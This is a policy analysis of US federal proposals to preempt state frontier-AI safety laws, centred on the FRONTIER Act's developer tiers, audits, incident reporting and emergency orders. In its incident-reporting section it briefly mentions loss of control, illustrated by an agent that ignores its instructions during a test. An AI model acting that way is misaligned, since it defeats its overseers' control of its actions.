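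The framework was a request to Congress, which would still have had to write the federal duties and decide how long preemption would last. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". A bill based on it would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a House Democrat to support a preemption bill before Trahan agreed.

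Blackburn published her own draft in the same month, with a title whose initials spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The draft has 17 titles and proposes far more regulation than the White House framework. Chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the FTC would set minimum safeguards. Public companies and federal agencies would have to report every quarter how many jobs they had cut or created because of AI. Another title would require participation in a federal program for evaluating advanced AI, and others cover product liability and digital copies of people's voices and faces.

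In return, the draft contains a general preemption clause, Section 1701, and separate provisions on state law for children's online safety and product liability. The draft covers so many subjects that it was hard to pass. For example, it would repeal Section 230, the law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, so a senator who wanted AI testing would also have had to accept a fundamental change to internet law.

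### Mandatory testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would impose federal duties without displacing any state law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to submit them to a testing program in the Department of Energy and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

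Developers would have to take part in the testing, but their models would not have to pass before release. If the tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the department would report the danger, and the developer could still release the model unless another law prevented it. But the bill would give officials information they now receive only when a company agrees to share it.

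Bullock describes a series of federal AI bills as notable mainly for being inoffensive, and considers S. 2938 one of the few exceptions. The bill has not reached a Senate vote. It went to the Commerce Committee under Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium, and it offered nothing to senators who mainly wanted to limit state regulation.

### What the Great American AI Act would require

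Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan had favored stronger oversight of AI. Their draft of June 4, 2026 combined the two aims. Title I contains the compromise on state law. Much of the 269-page draft covers education, jobs, research and cybersecurity.

The federal safety duties in the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) mostly follow SB 53 but would be stricter in several ways. The theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, so the developer in the earlier example would have to report it within 15 days. Because the draft counts each day of a violation separately, a large developer that went 90 days without a required safety framework could owe $90 million.

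Large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization for an audit every six months. The organization would judge whether the company complied with its framework and, unlike Illinois's auditors, whether the framework was good enough.

Under the draft, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor might have to compare faster drug discovery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The draft gives no method for making this comparison, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. CAISI, which would license the auditors and write the audit rules, could reduce such disagreement.

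It is less clear what would happen if an audit found problems. A developer could face a fine for failing to hire an auditor, denying the auditor access or misreporting the findings. But in response to the problems themselves, it would only have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any". Bullock considers this a serious gap, since a company might meet every procedural duty without fixing the problem. The Secretary of Commerce could partly close the gap by setting minimum standards for frameworks and risk management, because violating them could lead to a fine.

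The regime would also depend on whether CAISI had the staff to run it. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill, although CAISI could charge fees to auditors and large developers.

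### The line between development and use

Section 121 would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate activity from deployment onward, such as how companies offer or use a model. The draft would also leave in place laws that apply beyond AI, and people's right to sue under the common law.

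Suppose a state wants to prevent discrimination by models that rank job applicants. The result would depend on how it wrote its rule.

| State rule | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| A developer must test a hiring model for bias before release | Falls, because testing before release is part of development |
| Nobody may sell a hiring model that ranks equally qualified women below men | Unclear, because the rule covers sales but the seller may have to retrain the model |
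| An employer must tell applicants that it uses the model | Survives as a rule on use |
| An employer may not discriminate by sex, with or without AI | Survives as a general law |

The rule on sales shows why advocacy groups distrust the distinction. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the distinction breaks down because the core safety work on a model happens during development. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with California's slaughterhouse rules in *National Meat*. No federal preemption clause has used the words "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent. But the draft expressly protects state laws on offering and distributing AI products, which gives states a better argument than California had in *National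 Meat*.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace other laws too, including Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's replacement AI law. He is probably right about the Texas ban, at least where it covers development. His claim is less convincing for Colorado's consumer notices, because businesses give those once a tool is in use.

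The draft would also preempt state rules for models that its federal safety duties don't cover. Preemption applies to every AI model, including a small one that a local company has fine-tuned. The federal duties apply only to models above the 10^26 threshold, from developers with more than $50 million in revenue. If the company in the hiring example fell below either limit, the state's testing rule would no longer apply to it, and no federal safety duty would take that rule's place.

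### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

The draft's sponsors and their critics described its effect on the three frontier laws differently. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, and listed them separately from the laws it would "preempt". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the bill itself makes no such distinction.

The draft's text supports Roll Call's report. Section 121 has the word "Federalization" in its heading, but under the clause below it, no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law on development. The clause makes no exception for SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The draft protects state authority "under this Act", which means that state attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue under the federal law, but could no longer enforce their own states' rules on development.

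The main requirements of all three laws would therefore lose their force. A safety framework has to explain how a developer assesses a model's dangers and decides whether to release it, and Section 121 defines development in almost the same terms. Illinois's audit requirement would also lose its force, at least to the extent that the audit checks compliance with those requirements. New York and Illinois could no longer forbid a company from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement.

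Some of the other requirements might survive. New York's 72-hour deadline could still apply to an incident involving a model that the public already uses, because the duty would arise after deployment. A state could also defend its rules on internal use by arguing that a company deploys a model when it gives its own staff access. For the federal safety duties, the draft defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but the definition in Section 121 does not mention a third party. Courts might still hesitate to adopt a reading so far from the purpose of the section.

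### The California laws that the sponsors named

Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of its SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. The office objected that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects, while the draft would require transparency reports only from frontier developers. But those federal reports would not have to describe training data, so even the largest developers could stop publishing the summaries that California requires.

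SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to put identifying marks in the images, audio and video that their AI systems generate. The draft would have federal officials develop voluntary guidelines instead. Trahan's office did not say which part of SB 942 the draft would preempt. A duty to build marking into a model before release is most likely, while a duty to offer the public a tool for detecting AI-generated content looks more like a rule on deployment.

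In both cases, Californians would lose binding rules and gain no binding federal equivalent. The sponsors describe the draft as a way to raise state standards to the national level, a description that fits the frontier laws much better than these two cases.

### The three-year limit

The ban on state laws would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors presented this as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. But the federal duties on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents and audits would end on the same day, as would the section that establishes CAISI. Whistleblower protection would continue, but only for people who report violations of federal law, which would no longer include the draft's safety duties.

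The ban would also start before some of the duties that replace state law. If the draft had taken effect on March 1, 2027, for example, the schedule would have been:

- **March 1, 2027:** State laws on development lose their force. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model.
- **August 28, 2027:** CAISI's deadline for opening a channel for incident reports.
- **March 1, 2028:** Large developers must have a safety framework and an auditor.
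- **March 1, 2030:** The ban and the main federal duties expire.

Large developers could therefore go a year with no legal duty to have a safety framework, even in California, where state law now requires one. The federal duty would then apply for two years, enough for about four rounds of audits, or fewer if CAISI took longer than a year to license auditors.

The common expiry date gives both sides a reason to negotiate again, because developers would lose their protection from state laws and safety advocates would lose the federal audits. SB 53 and the other state laws would probably become enforceable again without new votes, since preemption suspends a state law but does not repeal it. But states could not enact new rules on development during the three years, which Bullock considers the greatest drawback. He expects the risks, and with them political support for stronger state laws,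 to grow in that time.

### Why the draft stalled and what became of it

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ARI and 203 state legislators opposed its limits on state law, while the industry group NetChoice objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Narrowing those limits could win over ARI and the legislators, but it would give companies less in return for accepting the audits. Bullock adds that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

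The draft's breadth was also a practical problem. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the sponsors split it into 11 bills, each covering all or part of one committee's area. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but Saxena also writes that this committee alone approved 11 bills, so the exact count is uncertain.

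The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 with a narrower preemption clause. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Splitting the draft let members support less disputed measures, such as research funding, without voting to limit state law. It also meant that those measures no longer gave members a reason to accept preemption.

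By September 17, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a package that recombined the bills. The election has since given Democrats a reason to wait until January.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | Federal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Ten years, then five in a failed compromise | No safety duties |
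| Defense bill attempt, November 2025 | Undefined, as leaders published no text | Undefined | Undefined |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Left to Congress, with child safety among the subjects to spare | Left to Congress | A "minimally burdensome" standard that Congress would write |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | A general preemption clause, with separate provisions for some subjects | No sunset on preemption in its list of sections | Duty of care for chatbots, reports on jobs, an evaluation program for advanced AI |
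| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), September 2025 | None | Seven years for the testing program | Mandatory federal testing before release |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Three years | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, audits every six months |

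## The FRONTIER Act and its treatment of state law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, is the narrower successor to the safety and preemption provisions of their June draft. It would place stricter duties on the largest developers than any state does, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. That phrase leaves unclear whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remain in force. In November Trahan proposed to preserve stronger state laws, but she has not published the text.

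### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is a very large one if they had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Three hypothetical companies, each with a model trained above the threshold, illustrate these tiers.

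| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $30 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer |
| Birch | $600 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Cedar | $40 billion | $30 billion | Very large |

A company has to pass both tests to move up. Alder spends enough but sells too little, so it would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. The bill therefore shares the state laws' weakness in covering well-funded laboratories with few customers. But it covers more companies like Birch. If Birch earned $300 million last year, it would need a safety framework under the bill but not under the state laws, which have a $500 million threshold.

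*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if training costs keep falling and hundreds of ordinary models pass 10^26 operations. But better training methods could also make a model dangerous with less computation than that, and only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

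### What every frontier developer must do

Alder would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report would be product information, as in the state laws. The report would also have to cover any catastrophic risk assessments Alder conducted under its safety framework, but Alder would not need a framework and so might have no assessments to report. A developer that first releases a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication if it sends the report to the government at that time.

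Alder would also have to report a critical safety incident to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it would have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The June draft allowed 15 days for most incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the changes, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm at all. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it, even though the state laws would require nothing until somebody got hurt. Loss of control of a model also counts without any injury, but the bill does not define the term, so companies might disagree about whether to report an agent that briefly ignored its instructions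 during a test.

Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million each, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate one. These fines apply to all frontier developers, while the states fine only large frontier developers for similar failures.

### Frameworks and compliance audits for large developers

Birch would have the same duties as Alder, and would also have to publish and follow a safety framework covering much the same subjects as the state laws require. It would also have to send the Under Secretary the same kind of confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

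Under the state laws, the company decides how demanding its framework is. The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements within 180 days, which could stop Birch from publishing a vague framework. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must conform to those requirements. But Section 4, which creates the duty to have a framework and sets the fine, never refers to them, so a company facing a fine could argue that it had complied with Section 4. Congress could remove this doubt by adding one sentence that requires frameworks to meet the minimum requirements.

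Birch must also register with the Commerce Department and, if it is privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The department would publish a list of registered developers. A large developer that builds or operates a frontier model without a current registration could owe $10,000 a day.

An outside auditor would check once a year whether Birch follows its framework. The wording of this requirement closely follows the Illinois law, including the ban on financial ties between auditor and developer. The bill is inconsistent about how much officials would see. One provision gives them access to a redacted audit report on request, while another requires a company that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

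### Assessing whether a framework is good enough

Suppose Birch and Cedar promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and both use a test of 50 multiple-choice questions. An auditor would check that the companies asked the questions and acted on the results as promised. If they did, both would pass, even though such a short test might miss a model that could guide someone through laboratory work.

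Birch would face no further outside review. Cedar, as a very large developer, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. The IVO could conclude that the quiz is too weak and recommend that biologists spend several weeks trying to get dangerous instructions from the model. The IVO would use the same standard as the June draft, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

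The IVO must submit an assessment at least every six months, covering internal use as well as released models. If Cedar received a critical one on June 1, the process would run as follows:

1. By June 15, Cedar tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
2. Within seven days of receiving that answer, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By July 1, Cedar sends the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion, and publishes the assessment with permitted redactions.

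If the IVO decides between regular assessments that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether Cedar has made the promised changes.

Cedar could still decline to make the changes. The bill would fine it for refusing access, missing a deadline or misstating the findings, but not for having inadequate safeguards. Publication would create some pressure, and a customer such as a bank might hesitate to use a model that had failed an assessment. But the government could force a change only through its minimum requirements for frameworks or, in the worst cases, an emergency order.

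Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, praised the bill but asked Congress to let officials act on gaps in a company's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the broader criticism that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of the FRONTIER Act, which requires Cedar to obtain a judgment on whether its practices are adequate but not to act on that judgment.

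### Who checks the verification organizations

An IVO needs a license from the Under Secretary, who must first find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan for assessing models is adequate. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into the statute because assessors can update their methods as models change. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

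Developers choose their own IVOs, so lenient IVOs have a commercial advantage. To counter this, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to report weaknesses, perhaps including some trivial ones.

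The bill makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger could lose its license but would owe the victims nothing. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", but that is only partly true given this immunity. Without some protection, few organizations might accept the work, since lawsuits over one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

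Cedar's duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, so the duty never begins if no organization qualifies.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. An IVO that discovers such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

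| Order | What the Secretary needs | Longest duration | How the developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days | An expedited hearing at the Commerce Department |
| Final | A written finding with its factual basis | 90 days | A suit in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | 90 days each time, with no limit on the number | The same |

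Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the same department issues the order and runs the hearing.

Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a mistaken order expire, a company could therefore lose 45 days of work and never get a ruling on the evidence. The bill reduces the danger of abuse by barring a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. A court reviewing a final order asks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, so a judge could uphold an order that he or she would not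 have issued. The order stays in force during the suit unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full term of a provisional order. A person who willfully violates one could also face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Orders normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by slightly altering the model.

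Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, had warned in a commentary on the June draft about officials relying on legally doubtful powers that gave the affected company no due process. Section 8 addresses that concern by requiring written reasons, deadlines and notice to Congress. But imminent risk is a demanding standard, and a model with serious weaknesses would probably not meet it without clear signs of an approaching disaster.

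### The three subjects closed to states

Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments related to that risk, and incident reports to government. The ban in the June draft was broader, covering any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models.

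These subjects cover most of what the three state frontier laws require, but several important rules fall outside them. California and Illinois could probably keep their whistleblower protections, because these restrict how a company treats its employees. The state protections would matter because the bill has none, which ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes. California's AB 2013 would probably survive too, since the training-data summaries it requires do not concern catastrophic risk.

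A state could even try to prohibit the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. Section 9 would not expressly displace such a rule, because a safety standard is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. The June draft almost certainly would have displaced it. However, the state would have trouble checking compliance without disclosures, audits or incident reports, and a developer could still argue that the rule obstructs the federal scheme.

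In other respects the clause is broader than its headings, which refer to "frontier AI", suggest. It covers developers of any AI model, including models below the 10^26 threshold. Section 9 would block a state from requiring catastrophic-risk reports from a company that trains a specialized biology model with 10^25 operations, even though the company would have no federal duties. The same would apply to companies that lost their federal duties because the Under Secretary raised the thresholds.

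The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophes. That could include a medical model giving patients dangerous advice. A court might read those words more narrowly because of the heading, but a state that wants such reports could not count on that.

### What "new" does to existing laws

The bill does not explain what makes an obligation new. A court could choose among at least three meanings.

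| Meaning of "new" | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | A state law passed next year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal act | Survive | Falls within the three subjects |
| Additional to the federal duties | Lose only the rules that go beyond federal law | Falls only where it goes beyond federal law |
| Created by a state AI law, whatever its date | Lose their rules on the three subjects | Falls within the three subjects |

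The ordinary meaning of "new" favors the states. A law from 2025 is not new in 2027, and courts try to give every word in a statute some effect. If Congress had wanted to remove all state rules on these subjects, it could have left out "new". The June draft expressly barred states from continuing existing laws "in effect", but the bill omits those words.

Developers could respond that the ban on enforcing laws suggests that it covers existing ones. But a ban on enforcement would also serve a purpose if Congress meant only later laws, because it would stop a state from applying a law passed in defiance of the ban. The developers have better evidence in the summary from Trahan's office, which describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. The summary shows what the sponsors wanted, though many judges give such documents little weight when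 the text supports a different reading.

The states would have a respectable case, but neither they nor the developers could plan with confidence. Illinois, for example, enacted its audit requirement in 2026, but companies do not have to comply until 2028. If the federal act passed in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the requirement dates from its enactment or from the day companies must comply. New York's office could face the same question each time it issued a regulation under the older RAISE Act. Congress could avoid these lawsuits by stating whether the clause covers laws enacted before a particular date.

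### What the savings clause keeps

The bill protects state laws of general application that do not target AI developers, such as ordinary negligence and fraud rules. It also protects state rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as those rules impose no substantive obligations on how developers train, evaluate or release models.

States could also continue to protect minors from AI systems. Had Utah's HB 286 passed, the savings clause would have covered its child protection plans, but not the three subjects in Section 9, which Broadband Breakfast describes as the core of the bill.

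The last exception lets states set rules for the AI that their own governments buy and use. California could try to make developers that sell to the state publish more about their risks than federal law requires. A developer could avoid this requirement by giving up the contract, so it would work best on companies that want government customers.

States would also keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for violating the federal act. But if the US attorney general sued first, states could not sue over the same violations while that case continued. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case.

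### Start dates and the missing time limit

Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to open the incident-reporting channel that companies would have to use to meet the 72-hour deadline.

If a court read Section 9 as displacing SB 53, a developer whose weights were stolen a month after enactment might have no statutory duty to tell any regulator. It would have to warn law enforcement within 24 hours, but only if lives were in imminent danger. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That change would close the gap without altering how power is eventually divided between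 the federal government and the states.

H.R. 9925 also has no expiry date, so both the federal duties and the limits on state law would be permanent. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported a three-year limit, but that applied only to the June draft. Safety groups would no longer risk losing the audits after three years, but states would have to persuade Congress to act if the federal rules proved too weak.

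### The reception by researchers and safety groups

Most of the public praise for the bill comes from *What They're Saying*, a release that Rep. Lori Trahan's office compiled within a week of the bill's introduction. The sponsors had an interest in making the release favorable. In it, Charlie Bullock, who had criticized the June draft in detail, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment valued outside evaluation as a way to see how companies use models internally.

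Even in this release, several supporters had reservations. Bullock wrote that flaws remained, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, wrote that important issues were unresolved. AVERI wanted clearer auditing provisions as well as the change in timing. In the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, called the bill a "positive step" because it recognizes that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, which endorses the bill's purpose more than its particular rules.

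ARI agreed that the bill was better than the draft but still opposed its limits on state law. Safety groups therefore disagree more about what states should give up to get the federal duties than about whether those duties are useful.

The LessWrong essay raises a more practical objection, that the bill barely creates the office that would run the system, and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered" one. The bill's text supports this concern, since it establishes the Under Secretary in a single definition and authorizes no money, although the June draft would have authorized funding for CAISI. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registration. The new office would have 180 days to write rules for frameworks and license applications and to open the reporting channels. Congress could fund the office separately, but until then the strictest parts of the bill might go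 largely unimplemented.

### Trahan's November outline

Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19, 2026, two weeks after the election, Trahan released an outline that would turn Section 9 into a floor. The new version would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Developers would face more disclosure and audit duties when they use AI systems to build new models largely without people (recursive self-improvement).

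A floor would settle much of the argument over the word "new", since a stronger state law would survive whatever its date. But someone would have to decide which laws are stronger, and the comparison is often difficult. With the July bill as the federal standard, the result for some existing rules might be:

| State rule | Compared with the July bill | Likely result under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15 days to report most incidents | Slower, and covers fewer incidents | Gives way |
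| Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois | The bill has none | Stands |
| Illinois's $3 million fine for a repeat violation | Higher per violation, but with no daily count | Disputed |
| Safety frameworks for companies with revenue above $500 million | Misses Birch, but covers some companies that spend less than $1 billion on AI | Disputed |

The effect on state law would depend largely on whether the final text compares individual rules or whole laws. Under a rule-by-rule comparison, California would lose its reporting deadline but keep its whistleblower section. Comparing whole laws would be simpler, since one decision could preserve or preempt all of SB 53, but a state law's weak provisions could then cause its strong ones to be preempted too.

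Congress could let judges decide whether a state law is more protective, or it could give that decision to an agency. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects people who use debit cards, lets a federal agency determine whether a state rule gives consumers greater protection. An agency could decide sooner than a court, and its decision would apply nationwide. But the Under Secretary would work for the Secretary of Commerce, and an administration hostile to state AI laws could declare many of them less protective. A state would be safer if the statute let it challenge such a decision in court and required the court to rule without deferring to the agency.

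For developers, a federal floor would remove little besides duplicate paperwork. A company that reports within 72 hours need only send the state a copy to meet a 15-day deadline. It would still have to follow every stricter state rule as well as the new federal duties.

### Prospects

The change threatens the bargain behind the bill, because a floor would remove most of the limits on state law that Rep. Jay Obernolte sought. His office presented the July version as a "national, risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

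The July version had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte's hope for a floor vote in December now looks unrealistic, because Democrats would gain little by passing the July text weeks before they take control of the House.

Trahan could probably pass a federal floor in the new House without Republican votes, but she would need Republican help to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. Obernolte's support would help with both, which gives him some influence even in the minority.

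The duties themselves are less divisive. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Congress could compromise by passing the federal duties without an express preemption clause and leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts with state law. Republicans who want to limit state law would have little reason to accept this unless another major incident made blocking the bill politically damaging.

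## What differing state laws cost

Industry associations argue that differing state laws make AI more expensive to build and use, and so slow its spread. The argument is strongest for small companies that sell or use AI products in many states. It is weak for the frontier laws, which apply to few companies and have mostly the same requirements. The best-known figure is an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate does not measure what differing laws cost small companies or frontier developers, because it attributes all the growth from AI in one forecast to preemption.

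### Four kinds of cost

A company has to find out which laws apply to it, usually by paying lawyers, even if it turns out that none do. This cost depends little on the company's size. A $50,000 legal review is 5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million a year, and 0.01% for one that takes in $500 million.

Companies may have to send the same facts to several offices. A large developer that assesses catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter will have to submit twelve summaries a year under the three frontier laws, instead of four under one. The extra copies should cost little, because the states require nearly the same content.

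Sometimes a company cannot obey one law without breaking another. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example on the December panel of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. A company might satisfy both requirements by having an outside service check ages and delete the data, though this costs money and some states may not accept it. A developer can obey all three frontier laws at once.

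**Delayed or withdrawn products** could be the largest cost and are the hardest to measure. CCIA's *2025 AI Landscape One Pager* (2025) warned that SB 53 and SB 243, California's law on chatbots and minors, "may unintentionally slow AI development". That was a prediction, and in its $600 billion estimate the association names no product that a company had delayed or withdrawn because of a state law. In a December release, CCIA (2026) again argued that inconsistent laws can raise compliance costs and hold back new technology, but gave no figure.

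### How CCIA reached $600 billion

Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, published the estimate on November 28, 2025, when House leaders were considering preemption in the defense bill. They had released no text, so he was estimating the effect of a law whose scope nobody knew. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) uses these inputs:

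| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on professional services over ten years | $1.3 trillion | Extended from $126 billion in fiscal 2024 |
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 15% | CCIA's own research |
| Increase in AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | CCIA's assumption |
| Increase in GDP due to AI by 2035 | 1.5% | Penn Wharton Budget Model |
| Share of that increase due to preemption | All of it | Implied by CCIA's method |
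| GDP in 2035 without the increase | $43.9 trillion | Congressional Budget Office (CBO) |
| Federal revenue as a share of GDP | 17.3% | CBO's historical average |

The first three inputs produce $39 billion in savings on federal contracts. Wagener multiplied the 15% productivity gain by the 20% increase in adoption to get 3%, applied that to $1.3 trillion, and assumed that competition would force contractors to pass on the savings. But this calculation is right only if another 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it, a 20% increase adds 8 workers per 100, and the savings fall to about $16 billion.

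The other $561 billion, about 94% of the total, is added tax revenue. For 2035, the calculation has three steps:

1. Start with CBO's projected GDP of $43.9 trillion.
2. Add 1.5% for AI, or about $659 billion.
3. Take 17.3% of that addition as federal revenue, or about $114 billion.

Wagener phased in the 1.5% evenly from 2026. The additions to GDP total about $3.2 trillion over ten years, and 17.3% of that is $561 billion.

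### The missing step from regulation to adoption

Wagener's revenue calculation doesn't estimate how much state laws slow adoption. He gives plausible reasons why they might. Software vendors could spend time on features for particular states, smaller markets could discourage investment, and the risk of lawsuits could raise insurance premiums. But he compares GDP "with federal preemption" to CBO's baseline and attributes the whole difference to preemption. This implies that AI would add nothing to the baseline before 2036 if state laws stayed in force.

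The forecast he relies on makes no such claim, and its model does not include state law as a variable. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, compared an economy that uses AI with one that does not. Arnon estimated how much work AI could do, how much labor cost it would save, and, based on the spread of computers, the internet and cloud computing, how fast businesses would adopt it.

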